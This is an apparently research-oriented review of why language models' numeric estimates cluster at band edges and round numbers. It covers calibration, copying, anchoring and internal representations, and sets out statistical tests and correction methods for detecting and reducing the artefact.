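Unlike these arbitrary choices, the prompts in *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), by Charles Lovering and colleagues at the AI company Kensho, had correct answers. A typical prompt described a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles and left the model to complete a sentence about the colour that someone drew. The probability of "red" should be just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

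The researchers scored each model by its Wasserstein distance, the amount of probability that would have to move to match the correct proportions. A perfect score is 0. The six models scored between 0.40 and 0.50, worse than the 0.27 for probabilities assigned at random. Much of the concentration appeared after instruction tuning.

Kensho later ran 10,000 new examples on each of several newer models. GPT-5.2 always favoured the more numerous colour, and GPT-4.1-mini almost always favoured the colour that came first in the sentence. The researchers had to switch reasoning off for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, because OpenAI provides token probabilities for these models only when reasoning is off. The results may therefore not apply to these models when they reason before answering.

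Red is a sensible single guess in the marble problem, so the models weren't exactly wrong, but their token probabilities did not match the chances described in the prompt. In the band example, too, a probability of 0.35 on 30 need not mean that 35% of such items are truly at 30. The test used a choice between two words instead of a numeric range, so it supports the idea that models concentrate on one answer, but it doesn't show which number that would be.

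In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), three model configurations gave single probabilities from 0 to 100%, and between 25% and 42% of their answers were at most 5% or at least 95%. When they instead listed five estimates with weights, the weighted average was that extreme in only 4% to 14% of cases. A single answer may omit a wide range of other values to which the model assigns some probability. However, asking for five estimates may itself make a model spread them out, and an average of varied numbers is rarely extreme.

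Together these results are good evidence that models often put nearly all their probability on one answer, but they do not explain why that answer should be a band's edge.

### Round numbers and the format of numbers

Language models may prefer round numbers because these are common in ordinary text. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues found another explanation by training small models from scratch on whole numbers from 0 to 2 million, written out in English words. The researchers chose how often each number occurred, so they could compare the models' probabilities with the true ones.

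The models learned most smooth patterns well. When all numbers were equally common, training reduced the KL divergence (a measure of mismatch that is 0 for a perfect match) from 0.228 to 0.004. Training did not reduce it at all for a pattern that depended on the remainder after division by 3, because the wording of a number gives no simple clue to that remainder.

Even when all numbers were equally common, the models gave too much probability to "one" through "ten", to the multiples of ten and to "one hundred". These numbers appear most often inside longer ones, as "forty" does in "two hundred and forty" and "forty six thousand". A model can therefore prefer round numbers even if no one rounded any numbers in its training data.

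These models had only about 6 million parameters and never saw digits or instructions. When numbers are written in digits, 40 is part of 140 and 400 but not of 46, so the same bias might favour somewhat different numbers. The experiment shows a possible source of the preference but doesn't establish what causes it in commercial models.

Writing a number in pieces does not by itself cause clustering. Song and Bahri trained small models to output a number digit by digit and describe the process as a tree. With binary digits and a range from 0 to 1, the first digit selects the lower or upper half, the second selects a quarter, and so on. Each digit thus works like a narrower band inside the previous one. For k digits and N training examples, they show that the expected squared error of the learned curve is approximately

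2^(−2k)/12 × ∫ f′(y)² dy + 2^k/N

where f is the true distribution and f′ its slope. The first term shrinks as the intervals get finer. The second grows, because more intervals leave fewer examples in each. With 16,384 examples, about five digits (32 intervals) worked best in their test. Models trained this way could reproduce smooth curves, so clustering is not an unavoidable result of writing one token at a time.

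But Song and Bahri's models learned from many examples with known numeric answers. A chat model that estimates the length of an office task may have had no comparable training. The usual training rule also rewards matching the right answer's tokens rather than being numerically close to it. If the right answer is 40, 49 shares a digit with it and 39 does not, even though 39 is closer.

#### Boundaries inside the model

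At each layer, a model computes a long list of values, called a *hidden state*, for each token. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* tested whether hidden states change abruptly at certain numbers. The study gave six models sentences containing numbers from 4 to 20 and measured how far apart the hidden states were. The hidden states for numbers on opposite sides of 10, such as 9 and 10, were farther apart than the sizes of the numbers alone would predict. The same happened at 100, where the effect was 4 to 13 times as strong.

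The effect was absent at 15 and negligible at 150. It was also absent at the boundary between hot and cold temperatures, which is meaningful but involves no change in the number of digits. The study concludes that the written form of a number can create an internal boundary.

These results don't show how a model treats a cutpoint set by a prompt, because none of the tests told the model that one category ended at 10 and another began there. The closest control replaced numbers with invented words and stated their order, which produced only a slight effect, far weaker than with real numbers. The digit-count effect might carry over to a band that ends at 10 or 100, where the number of digits changes, but that wouldn't apply to a band that ends at 30.

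The warping separates 9 from 10 more sharply, which might help a model choose the right side of a boundary. But it does not predict clustering at 10, because it gives no reason to answer 10 for an item whose value is 14. When the researcher altered the hidden states of Llama 3 8B, its number comparisons were affected mainly when the changes were made in early layers, whereas the warping was strongest in later layers.

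#### Preferences that depend on the range

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, examined the internal workings of models that had to pick any number from a range. When the range was 1 to 30, Qwen3 4B gave 79% of its probability for valid numbers to 17. When the range was 1 to 40, it answered 17 in only 2% of sampled replies. That share rose to 77% after the researchers switched off one of the model's many thousands of internal units.

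In another test, the researchers changed a single internal value just before the answer, and the model wrote 15 instead of 17. They had removed the change before the model processed the first digit, which was 1 in both answers, but the second digit still changed. The first digit alone therefore did not determine the second.

Huang and Liu do not establish where the preference for 17 came from, but their results are evidence against a fixed set of numbers that models favour whatever the range. The preference for round numbers also changes with the task, as *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* showed. In *Rescaling confidence*, irregular limits such as 7 and 79 reduced clustering at multiples of 5 but did not remove it.

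The preference for round numbers is well established, but its origin is not.

### Copying and anchoring

The most direct evidence of copying comes from small models solving arithmetic problems. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, gave three models a correct worked solution, inserted a wrong number just before the place for the final answer, and let them finish. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B repeated the wrong number 87% to 95% of the time, while Gemma 2 2B did so 12% to 19% of the time.

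How often Qwen copied the number depended on the wording around it. Qwen copied it in 89% of cases when the text said "the answer is", in 45% when the number stood alone, and in 21% when it followed the word "Note". Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were more selective, copying at most about 30% of wrong numbers.

In a two-step question, a model that has just written "30 to 50" has the number 50 immediately before its answer, in a phrase that is clearly about the answer. If Liu's mechanism operates there, the model should answer 50 more often than 30, which is the opposite of what the digit-by-digit calculation suggests. But Liu's models had finished calculating and only had to report a result, whereas a model that has chosen a band still has to make an estimate.

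Stating a range doesn't always lead models to copy its endpoints. When *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* asked for a random integer, the tuned models almost never gave either end of the range, and base models gave each end only 30% to 60% as often as they gave each number in between, on average. However, a request for a random number, unlike a request for an estimate, may invite an answer that doesn't look obvious. In the grading experiments, GPT-5-mini often gave 2.04 and 15.74, the top scores on unusual scales, which fits copying better than a preference for round numbers.

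In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) counted how often answers repeated a number from the prompt. Four models solved probability problems that stated several percentages. On a scale from 0 to 100, 31% of responses (40 of 128) repeated one of those numbers, compared with about 1% on scales from 0 to 13 and 0 to 15.

Jhang warns against concluding from the drop that the original scale encouraged copying. A model can't repeat 40 on a scale that stops at 15, for example. After Jhang converted all answers to percentages and counted approximate matches, the scale made no clear difference. The smaller scales also increased the average error by about 7 percentage points, even though they produced fewer repeated numbers.

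#### Numbers that shift an estimate without reappearing

A number in a prompt can also influence a model's estimate even when the estimate doesn't repeat it, an effect known in people as anchoring. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) tests this with a pair of questions similar to a two-step question. The first asks whether, for example, Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and the second asks how many there are.

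Jhang used facts from the same collection, along with new ones, and told the models that the comparison number came from a random generator. The number was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. Jhang measured the effect with an index:

[ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

The index is 0 if the comparison number had no effect and 1 if the estimates moved fully in proportion to it. It averaged 0.95 for Qwen3 8B and 0.04 for the larger gpt-oss-120b. Qwen's estimates were thus typically about 2.2 times as high after the high number as after the low one, while gpt-oss-120b's were about 3% higher. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also showed small effects.

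Newer and larger models thus seem to resist this kind of anchor, at least for facts. That resistance may not extend to estimates made with bands. A model can ignore the comparison number when it already knows the fact, but nobody can look up how long a particular office task would take. The band's edges are also relevant to the question, unlike a random number, so a model has good reason to consider them.

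In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) found anchoring even though the models had to reply with a letter and so could not simply repeat the digits. They put an irrelevant number in a sentence about a slot machine, then asked one of 100 factual questions with nine lettered answers. In the tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B, a low number moved the probability-weighted average answer down by 14% of the range of options, and a high number moved it up by 20%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 6% and 2%.

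The researchers also traced the effect through the connections between a model's components. The effects of low and high anchors passed through almost the same layers, so it is plausible that the two edges of a band act through the same internal route. However, the researchers tested only one anchor at a time. A band supplies two, and equal pulls towards 30 and 50 could cancel in the average. Anchoring would then not show on a chart, whereas copying produces visible clusters at both edges.

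The distinction between copying and anchoring also matters for studies of grading. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that seven of eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included details of an earlier score. Because the added text contained more than the score, the study does not isolate the effect of the score itself.

Causal evidence shows that models can copy and anchor. Either mechanism could plausibly explain why estimates cluster at band edges, but this remains unproven because nobody has varied the edges while measuring the probabilities of the numbers between them.

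### What a written band does to the next answer

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied how a model's own earlier answer affects a later one. Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different question about chess. The two conversations differed by a single token, so any change in the second answer had to come from that token.

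The earlier answer influenced the later one in all 22 open models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each answer shifted the hidden states in a consistent direction. When Armstrong removed that direction, at most 17% of the effect remained in any model. Removing a random direction from the tuned models left at least 75% of the effect.

A category that a model has written can affect its later answers beyond what the category literally implies, but the direction of the effect is less predictable. In one model, changing only the general instructions at the start of the conversation reversed how the model's components responded to the earlier answer. The questions were yes-or-no, and Armstrong chose the first answer regardless of what the model would have answered, so the result cannot show whether writing "30 to 50" moves a later number towards the edges or the middle of that range.

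The band may not cause the number. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that models often settle on one of a fixed set of answers before the answer appears in their text, including when that answer is wrong. If a model similarly settles on "about 30" before it writes the band, the band only describes the number, and an open-ended question would produce the same cluster of estimates.

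#### Hedging

Hedging can be a good strategy. Suppose a model thinks there is a 55% chance that an item belongs in the band from 30 to 50 and a 45% chance that it belongs in the band from 50 to 70, and knows nothing finer. The best estimate under squared error is

0.55 × 40 + 0.45 × 60 = 49

The model chooses the lower band because it is more likely, then answers 49. If the upper band has only a 20% chance, the best estimate is 44, well below the edge. Hedging therefore makes estimates cluster at an edge only when the model assigns the two bands nearly equal probability.

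The result is different when bands get wider as the values rise. If the next band runs from 50 to 90, the first calculation gives 53.5, which is above the chosen band, so the best permitted answer is exactly 50. If the other band is instead the one from 10 to 30, the same calculation gives 31, which is inside the chosen band. With widening bands, hedging should therefore put more answers exactly on upper edges than on lower ones.

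Hedging of this kind is a reasonable hypothesis, but none of these studies measured it, so it has no direct support yet. Kensho's marble results count somewhat against it, because a model that assigns a 99.7% probability to one of two nearly equal options shows little uncertainty to hedge.

#### Defaults

A request for a random number is an extreme case of having no information beyond the range. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, the tuned models' most common favourites were 7 for the range 1 to 10, 17 for 1 to 30 and 42 for 1 to 100. These models clearly have defaults, but defaults need not be midpoints. Claude Haiku's scores on the Thai bar essays may reflect a midpoint default.

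Estimates may differ from random choices here, because the midpoint is a sensible estimate when the band is the only information a model has about an item, whereas no number is a better random choice than any other. Some of the clustering in two-step data plausibly comes from a lack of information, but researchers should not look for this clustering only at the midpoint.

### Measurements that could separate the mechanisms

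With an open-weight model, a researcher could record the probability of every permitted number for each item, then change one part of the prompt at a time.

A researcher could test for a lack of information by keeping the chosen band and deleting the item's description. If the probabilities of the numbers barely change, the description was contributing little within the band. A milder test would swap the descriptions of two items in the same band, so that the prompt still looks normal.

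Copying depends on which numbers are in the text and where they appear. To test for this, a researcher could have the model write the band as "50 down to 30" instead of "30 to 50". If the larger cluster of estimates moves from 50 to 30, the model is repeating the last number it wrote. Replacing the written range with a letter, such as "band C", would remove the edges from the model's own answer but leave them in the list of choices. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) used a more systematic method for anchors, which calculates how much each part of a prompt contributes by combining it with different sets of the other parts.

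The probability a model assigns to each band just before choosing one can help test whether hedging causes the clustering. If it does, estimates for items placed in the 30–50 band should cluster near 50 when the higher band was the second most probable, and near 30 when the lower band was. Copying and a preference for round numbers give no reason to expect this split, but items whose true values lie near an edge would also produce it.

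The effect of choosing the most probable number is the easiest to isolate because researchers need no new prompt. They can compare the answers at a temperature near zero with the full set of probabilities from the same run. If the model gives 30 a probability of 0.35, most of the clustering at 30 comes from the selection method, whereas at 0.98 the clustering is already present in the model's probabilities.

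Token probabilities are often unavailable for closed models, so researchers have to estimate them by asking the same question many times. With 100 answers, an estimate of 0.35 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.09, which is enough to distinguish 0.35 from 0.98 but not to detect a small change in the size of a cluster. If a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning can also differ on every run, and any number in it is another number the model could copy.

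## Tests for detecting the artefact

The easiest tests use only the answers a researcher already has. They can show that answers cluster at the cutpoints, but not that the cutpoints cause the clustering. To establish that, the researcher has to move the cutpoints and have the model rate the same items again.

### Plots and counts

A chart should give every distinct answer its own bar and mark each cutpoint with a line. If one bar covers 40 to 44 percent, a spike at exactly 40 looks like a broad bulge. Barreca, Lindo and Waddell (2011), in *Heaping-Induced Bias in Regression-Discontinuity Designs*, recommend fine-grained charts to economists because the usual ones average over intervals wide enough to hide heaping.

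The number of distinct values also matters, because a model may use very few of those the prompt allows. In *Beyond 0–100* (also titled *Rescaling confidence*), Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer test questions and state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Even training on finer numbers may not help. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4o estimated the age at which people learn each word. The model tended to give whole numbers, although the prompt allowed decimals and it had been further trained on 2,000 human ratings that included them.

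The *edge share* is the proportion of answers that exactly equal the minimum or maximum of the chosen band. It is hard to interpret without knowing the share expected by chance. In a band from 20 to 40 percent, a model that picked whole numbers at random would land on an edge 10% of the time (2 values in 21). The figure would be 40% if it picked only multiples of 5, and 67% if it picked only multiples of 10. The chance share should therefore be based on the values the model actually gives, not all the values the prompt permits.

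A model can have a low edge share and still give coarse numbers. On the 15 Thai bar answers that Akarajaradwong and colleagues used to compare graders, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an edge share of zero but gave only two different scores.

### Indices made for ages

Demographers have similar trouble with censuses, because people who are unsure of their age tend to give one that ends in 0 or 5. Whipple's index measures this tendency. The United Nations Statistics Division's *Demographic Yearbook 2023* calculates it for ages 23 to 62:

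W = 100 × 5 × (people reporting 25, 30, 35, … or 60) / (people reporting any age from 23 to 62)

A fifth of the ages in that range are multiples of 5, so W is 100 if people have no preference for those ages and 500 if everyone reports one of them.

For a model's answers, the same index is 100 times the observed share of multiples of 5, divided by the share expected if every permitted value were equally common. In Dai and Wang's study, 94.2% of GPT-5.2's answers on the scale from 0 to 100 were multiples of 5, which gives an index of about 453. The preference was weaker but still strong on a scale from 3 to 38, where the share was 58.3% and the index about 300.

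Myers's index covers all ten final digits. A simple count of final digits misleads when a population shrinks with age, because more people are then aged 10 than 19, even if everyone reports correctly. Myers's method repeats the count from ten successive starting ages and adds the results, which largely removes this effect. The index is half the sum of the absolute deviations of the digits' shares from 10%. It estimates the share of people who would have to report a different final digit to make the distribution even. In *Digit Preference*, Rodríguez applies the index to ages in the Philippines in 1990. The share of ages ending in 0 falls from 12.6% to 11.3% after the adjustment, and the index is 1.9. Estimates of task length need the same adjustment if short tasks outnumber long ones.

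The method also works for units other than ten. When mothers in Bangladesh reported how many months they had breastfed, 63% of the adjusted answers were multiples of 12 and another 25% were odd multiples of 6, giving an index of 71. Some mothers may really have stopped on a child's birthday, which would raise the index just as rounding does, though Rodríguez notes that other evidence makes this unlikely.

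Whipple's index and Myers's index cannot separate a preference for round numbers from attraction to band edges when the cutpoints are round. Suppose the bands are 0 to 20, 20 to 40, 40 to 60, 60 to 80 and 80 to 100 percent. One model answers only with edges (20, 40, 60 or 80), and another only with midpoints (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90). Every answer ends in 0, so both models get the maximum Whipple's index and a Myers's index of 90.

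Counting edges and round numbers separately makes them harder to confuse. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* excluded the two ends of each range from its counts of round numbers, and counted multiples of 10 separately from other multiples of 5. But excluding the ends can leave too few values to compare. In the range 1 to 5, tuned models appeared to strongly prefer odd numbers, but the only odd number left was 3, which was usually their most common choice. In bands from 20 to 40 and 40 to 60, excluding the edges leaves only the midpoints, 30 and 50, as multiples of 10.

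### Jumps and excess mass

Economists look for unusual clusters at thresholds because people may adjust their income or working hours to qualify for a benefit or avoid a tax. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, introduced a test for a jump in the distribution. The researcher first draws a very detailed histogram in which no bar crosses the threshold, then fits a smooth line to the bars on each side. If f₋ and f₊ are the heights at which the two lines reach the threshold, the size of the jump is

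θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

The argument is that the distribution would be smooth without the threshold, so θ would be close to zero. McCrary found no jump at 50% in candidates' vote shares in US House elections, where nobody can control the result precisely. He found a clear jump in House votes on bills, where members can bargain until a bill just passes.

This test is poorly suited to language-model data because it is designed to detect a difference between the two sides of a threshold, not a spike at one value. Barreca and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations, with 80% spread evenly from −100 to 100 and 20% on multiples of 10. The bar at zero was more than three times as high as its neighbours, but a test of this kind still missed it at most *bandwidths* (a bandwidth is the distance from the threshold within which the test uses data). McCrary also warns that the test can fail when observations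 move in both directions. This could well happen at an inner cutpoint, which can attract answers from both sides.

A result of "no significant jump" can also reflect a small sample. McCrary gives an approximate standard error for θ:

√[(24/5) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) / (nh)]

Here n is the number of observations and h is the bandwidth. With 500 answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a bandwidth of 10, the standard error is 0.44, so the density on one side of the cutpoint could be more than twice that on the other without a significant result. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 such tests on data from 36 published studies, and in over 44% of them could not rule out a 50% upward jump.

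*Bunching estimators* measure the size of the spike. As the World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!* explains, the researcher leaves out a window around the threshold, fits a smooth curve to the rest of the distribution and extends it across the gap. The excess mass is the observed number of cases in the window minus the number the curve predicts. Researchers usually repeat the calculation with different windows and curves to see whether the result holds.

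The method assumes that the distribution would have been smooth without the threshold. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) shows that a pile at a single threshold is not enough to determine how strongly people respond, even with more data, because a different underlying distribution could produce the same pile. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) points out that even a precisely measured pile may contain little information about people's responses if most of it would have existed anyway.

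Real quantities often cluster at particular values. In *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019) found that wages cluster at round numbers in administrative records, including those of online labour markets. Rounding by survey respondents cannot be the cause in such records. Barreca and colleagues give the eight-hour day as another example. A model that estimates wages or shift lengths should reproduce these clusters, and a bunching estimator would count them as excess mass.

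Heaping elsewhere on the scale creates a different difficulty. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* used Pakistani tax records to study incomes at which the tax rate on a person's whole income jumped. Those thresholds were round numbers, and almost 60% of self-employed people reported their income in whole thousands of rupees, so the researchers compared each threshold with similar round numbers that were not thresholds. This did not work at the lowest incomes, where all the most prominent round numbers were thresholds.

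Bands 20 points wide cause nearly the same problem. Suppose a model rates 500 items and gives 90 of them exactly 40, where a smooth curve predicts 6, an excess of 84. To allow for roundness, the researcher looks at 30 and 50, which each have 55 answers and an excess of 49. Subtracting 49 from 84 leaves 35 answers that the cutpoint seems to explain. But 30 and 50 are the midpoints of their bands. If 15 of the excess answers at each are there because the model defaulted to the midpoint, roundness explains only 34 of the answers at 40, and the cutpoint explains 50. The chart alone can't show whether 35 or 50 is right.

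### Moving the cutpoints

Rating the same items with different bands removes the need to guess what the distribution would have looked like. The *edge excess* at a value is

share of items given that value when it is a cutpoint − share given it when it is not

The difference between the two sets of ratings is the effect of making 40 a cutpoint. Items that truly belong at 40 percent and any general tendency to answer 40 affect both sets equally, so they cancel out.

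Pakistan's 2008 tax reform provided a test of this kind for wage earners, because it removed the old thresholds. The clusters disappeared at every threshold the study examined, except possibly 500,000 rupees, where a small cluster remained. Another rule still applied at that amount, exempting many people who earned less from filing a return. For reforms that introduce or move a threshold, *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) suggests checking the assumed curve against the distribution from before the reform. Researchers studying a language model can generate the comparison data whenever they need it.

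#### A worked example

In this invented example, a model rates 500 items with cutpoints at 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, then rates them again with cutpoints at 15, 35, 55 and 75 percent. The band from 20 to 40 percent becomes 15 to 35 percent.

| Answer | Items, cutpoints at 20, 40, 60, 80 | Items, cutpoints at 15, 35, 55, 75 | Edge excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 (2%) | 30 (6%) | 4 points |
| 20 | 70 (14%) | 35 (7%) | 7 points |
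| 35 | 15 (3%) | 45 (9%) | 6 points |
| 40 | 90 (18%) | 40 (8%) | 10 points |

The model answers 40 for 18% of the items when 40 is a cutpoint and for 8% when it is not. The cutpoint therefore accounts for 10 of the 18 percentage points, or 50 items. The other 8 points reflect round-number preference, items whose true value is near 40, or both.

The standard error has to allow for the fact that the same items appear twice. Suppose 30 items get a 40 both times, 60 get it only when 40 is a cutpoint (call this number b), and 10 get it only when it is not (c). With n items, the edge excess is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

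√[(b + c) − (b − c)²/n] / n

The standard error here is √(70 − 5)/500, or 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.8 to 13.2 points. A formula for two separate groups of 500 items would give a standard error of 2.1 points, because it does not account for the items that got the same answer twice. If the model had changed some answers at random, about as many items would have moved to 40 as away from it.

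With 100 items and the same percentages, the correct standard error would be 3.6 points, so the test could detect an excess of 10 points but not one of 5. The formula also treats items as independent, so if many items come from the same document, the researcher should calculate the uncertainty by document.

#### Choosing the new cutpoints

Shifting the bands by 5 points rather than 10 keeps the old cutpoints from becoming the new midpoints. If the band from 20 to 40 became 30 to 50, a model that defaulted to midpoints would keep answering 40, and the edge excess would look too small.

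The bands should also keep their width, because a change of width can alter answers by itself. When Kim and colleagues widened a grading range from 0.74–1.48 to 0.74–15.74, the share of converted scores that differed from the reference by more than 10 points fell from 16.0% to 9.6%. Moving all the cutpoints up or down changes the widths of the first and last bands, so the inner cutpoints give the cleanest comparison. The list of choices can also affect which band a model picks, so the researcher should check whether answers have shifted across the whole scale.

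At least one set of cutpoints should not be round, because 15 and 35 are still multiples of 5. If a third run uses 13, 33, 53 and 73, and the model answers 33 for 28 items, compared with one item in the first run, roundness cannot explain the cluster at 33.

The absence of a cluster at 33 would be harder to interpret, because a model might produce clusters at edges only when they are round. The edge excess would then be large at 40 and zero at 33. Using two or three non-round sets is safer than using one, since a single set may be unusual. In the grading experiments of Kim and colleagues, the same judge often gave the maximum score when it was 2.04 but seldom when it was 7.2.

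In Dai and Wang's confidence study, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 for 68.4% of questions on a scale from 0 to 100. This could reflect attraction either to the top of the scale or to a familiar number. When the scale ended at 97, 93.8% of its answers were multiples of 5, so at most about 6% could have been 97. Most of the cluster therefore did not move with the top of the scale. An inner cutpoint might behave differently, because the study tested a single score on a scale whose maximum meant certainty.

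Only the bands should change, while the rest of the prompt, the model version and the settings stay the same. Each rating should use a new conversation so that an earlier answer cannot influence it. A clear edge excess then shows that the boundaries caused the extra answers, but not which of those answers are wrong or what the correct answers would be.

### Testing whether the number carries information

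A model's numbers may contain nothing beyond the band even if they don't cluster at the edges. The direct test is to take the items in one band and see whether the higher numbers go with higher values of an outside measure, such as timed durations. Researchers can combine several bands in one regression:

outside measure = a separate constant for each band + β × number + error

If β is indistinguishable from zero in a large sample, the numbers add no detectable linear information to the bands.

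The correlation across all items cannot show whether a model distinguishes items within a band, because choosing the right band is enough to make it high. The correlation inside a band will be lower even for a good estimator, since the true values vary less there. Suppose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a model's open estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation is 0.94 across the whole scale and 0.50 among items whose true values lie between 20 and 40. A fair benchmark is therefore the correlation between human estimates and true values inside the same band.

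The closest published example concerns single scores. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a result from ELITR-Bench, which tests question answering about meetings. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10, but when compared with human scores, its grades formed only three distinct groups: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. A 9 therefore did not reliably indicate a better answer than a 7.

Clustered numbers can still be informative. Dai and Wang calculated how often a model gave higher confidence to a correct answer than to an incorrect one, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%, but the six models scored between 74% and 88% despite using few distinct values. Removing clusters does not guarantee better estimates. When Jhang used smaller response scales, models repeated fewer numbers from the prompt but made larger errors.

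If no outside measure exists, a second rating, such as the one from the moved-cutpoint test, can stand in for it. In the invented example, suppose the model first put 200 items in the band from 20 to 40, and gave 120 of them a number below 35 and 80 of them 35 or more. With the new bands, it puts 25% of the lower group and 60% of the higher group in a band that starts at 35 or above. If the first numbers had been arbitrary within the band, these percentages would have been about equal, so the numbers contained information that the first bands did not.

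Passing this test shows that the model is consistent, not that it is accurate. A model that always gave higher numbers to longer descriptions would pass. Ratings from people or from a different model are better evidence of accuracy, though two models may share a bias.

Barreca and colleagues propose a regression that can help identify what kinds of items end up in a cluster. It tests whether items at the clustered value differ from those just above and below it, after allowing for a gradual trend. For example, if items rated exactly 40 have much shorter descriptions than those rated 38 or 42, the model may be using 40 when it has little information.

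### What to report

Anyone who publishes numbers from a two-step question should report at least:

- the full prompt, the model version and settings, and which band includes each cutpoint
- a table or chart of every distinct answer, with the cutpoints marked, and a data file that records both the band and the number for each item
- the number of distinct values, the share taken by the three most common, and the edge share beside the share expected by chance
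- for any share above a cutpoint, the result for both "at least" and "more than"
- the edge excess, with its paired standard error, from re-rating a random sample of items with at least one round and one non-round set of new cutpoints
- the relationship between the numbers and an outside measure or second rating inside each band, or a statement that nobody has tested it

The researcher already has the data for all but the last two items. If the researcher has not moved the cutpoints, the report should describe any spike as heaping and leave its cause open. Readers should treat a difference between two estimates in the same band as unverified unless someone has tested the numbers inside the bands.

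## Methods for correcting the bias and how well they work

A researcher who finds that answers cluster at the cutpoints can change the question, use more of the model's output, or adjust the answers already collected. None of the studies in this section tested a correction on a two-step question. The experiments with models mostly used single scores, and the methods for adjusting existing data come from work on people, so this section relies partly on arithmetic to estimate how well the corrections would work on two-step questions.

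### Asking for the number without bands

The simplest change is to ask the model for the number alone and use a program to assign the band afterwards. The prompt then contains no band edges for the model to copy. Models will still tend to give round numbers, so many answers may be exactly 4 hours. But the researcher can choose cutpoints that models rarely give, such as 3.7 hours, so that hardly any answers fall on a boundary.

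Asking for a number without listing the categories removes the written description of each category, which a second reader could use to check the choice. A researcher who needs both the number and the category can ask for the category in a separate conversation and count how often the two answers conflict.

Studies of people suggest that heaping in open answers often does little harm. *Loss of power by degree of heaping in covariables* describes a simulation based on a German health study, in which 12.6% of participants gave a heaped age for their diagnosis of high blood pressure. The bias in a regression coefficient was small unless a very large share of people gave heaped answers and the heaping categories were broad. Language models can easily meet the first condition, as GPT-5.2 did in Dai and Wang's confidence study.

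### Varying the cutpoints between calls

A researcher who wants to keep the bands can vary the cutpoints from call to call. Suppose the bands are 20 percentage points wide and a model always answers with the lower edge of the correct band. The researcher asks about each of two items four times, moving the cutpoints up by 5 points each time.

| True value | Cutpoints at 20, 40 | at 25, 45 | at 30, 50 | at 15, 35, 55 | Average answer |
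|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 38 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 27.5 |

With fixed cutpoints at 20 and 40, both items get a 20. Averaging over varied cutpoints restores the 5-point difference between them, but both averages are still 10.5 points too low, about half the width of a band. Varying the cutpoints therefore breaks up the spikes and makes the error nearly equal for every item, but it doesn't remove a preference for one edge. If the model chose the two edges equally often, the errors would cancel over many calls.

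This calculation assumes that the model always picks the correct band. New cutpoints might also change which band it picks, as new answer categories did for German television viewers. With only one call per item, random cutpoints would prevent a large spike at any one value, but each answer would be as inaccurate as before.

### Asking for a low, a middle and a high estimate

Asking for three estimates instead of one can show how uncertain an answer is, but the ranges that models give are usually too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), ranges meant to contain the right answer 99% of the time contained it 65% of the time. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), 95% ranges contained the right answer 9% to 44% of the time, and more reasoning gave no consistent benefit. Newer models that could search for information did better on forecasts in *QuantSightBench*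 (2026), but their 90% ranges still contained the right answer too rarely, 79.1% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.3% for GPT-5.4.

*Conformal prediction* can repair the ranges. The researcher compares them with the true answers for a sample of questions, finds how much wider they would have to be, and widens all the others to match. Epstein and colleagues reached 99% this way. But widening a range does not make the middle estimate more accurate, and these tests do not show whether middle estimates cluster less than single ones. In a two-step question, the model could also easily reuse the band's edges as its low and high answers, so it is safer to ask for the three estimates without bands.

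### Allowing fractions

Models often give only whole numbers, but a prompt can tell them that fractions are welcome. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested this on 2,780 health and life science articles. Models used each article's title and abstract to score its research quality from 1 to 4, and the study compared these scores with one human expert's.

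In one typical run with whole-number scores, Google's Gemma3 27b gave 95% of the articles a 3. When the prompt allowed "a value between", the model used 14 to 18 different values, and the average rank correlation with the human scores rose slightly, from 0.348 to 0.377. The new scores still clustered, and in one run 76% of the articles received 2.7, 3 or 3.2.

The gain did not occur with every model. Prompts that allowed fractions did worse with ChatGPT 4.1-mini, and Llama 4 Scout almost never used a fraction even when the prompt allowed it. Researchers therefore have to test the wording on the model they plan to use.

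### Comparing items in pairs

A researcher can also avoid numbers by asking which of two tasks takes longer, repeating the question for many pairs, and fitting a scale to the results. The usual method is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each item i a score zᵢ such that

probability that i beats j = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(zᵢ) + e^(zⱼ))

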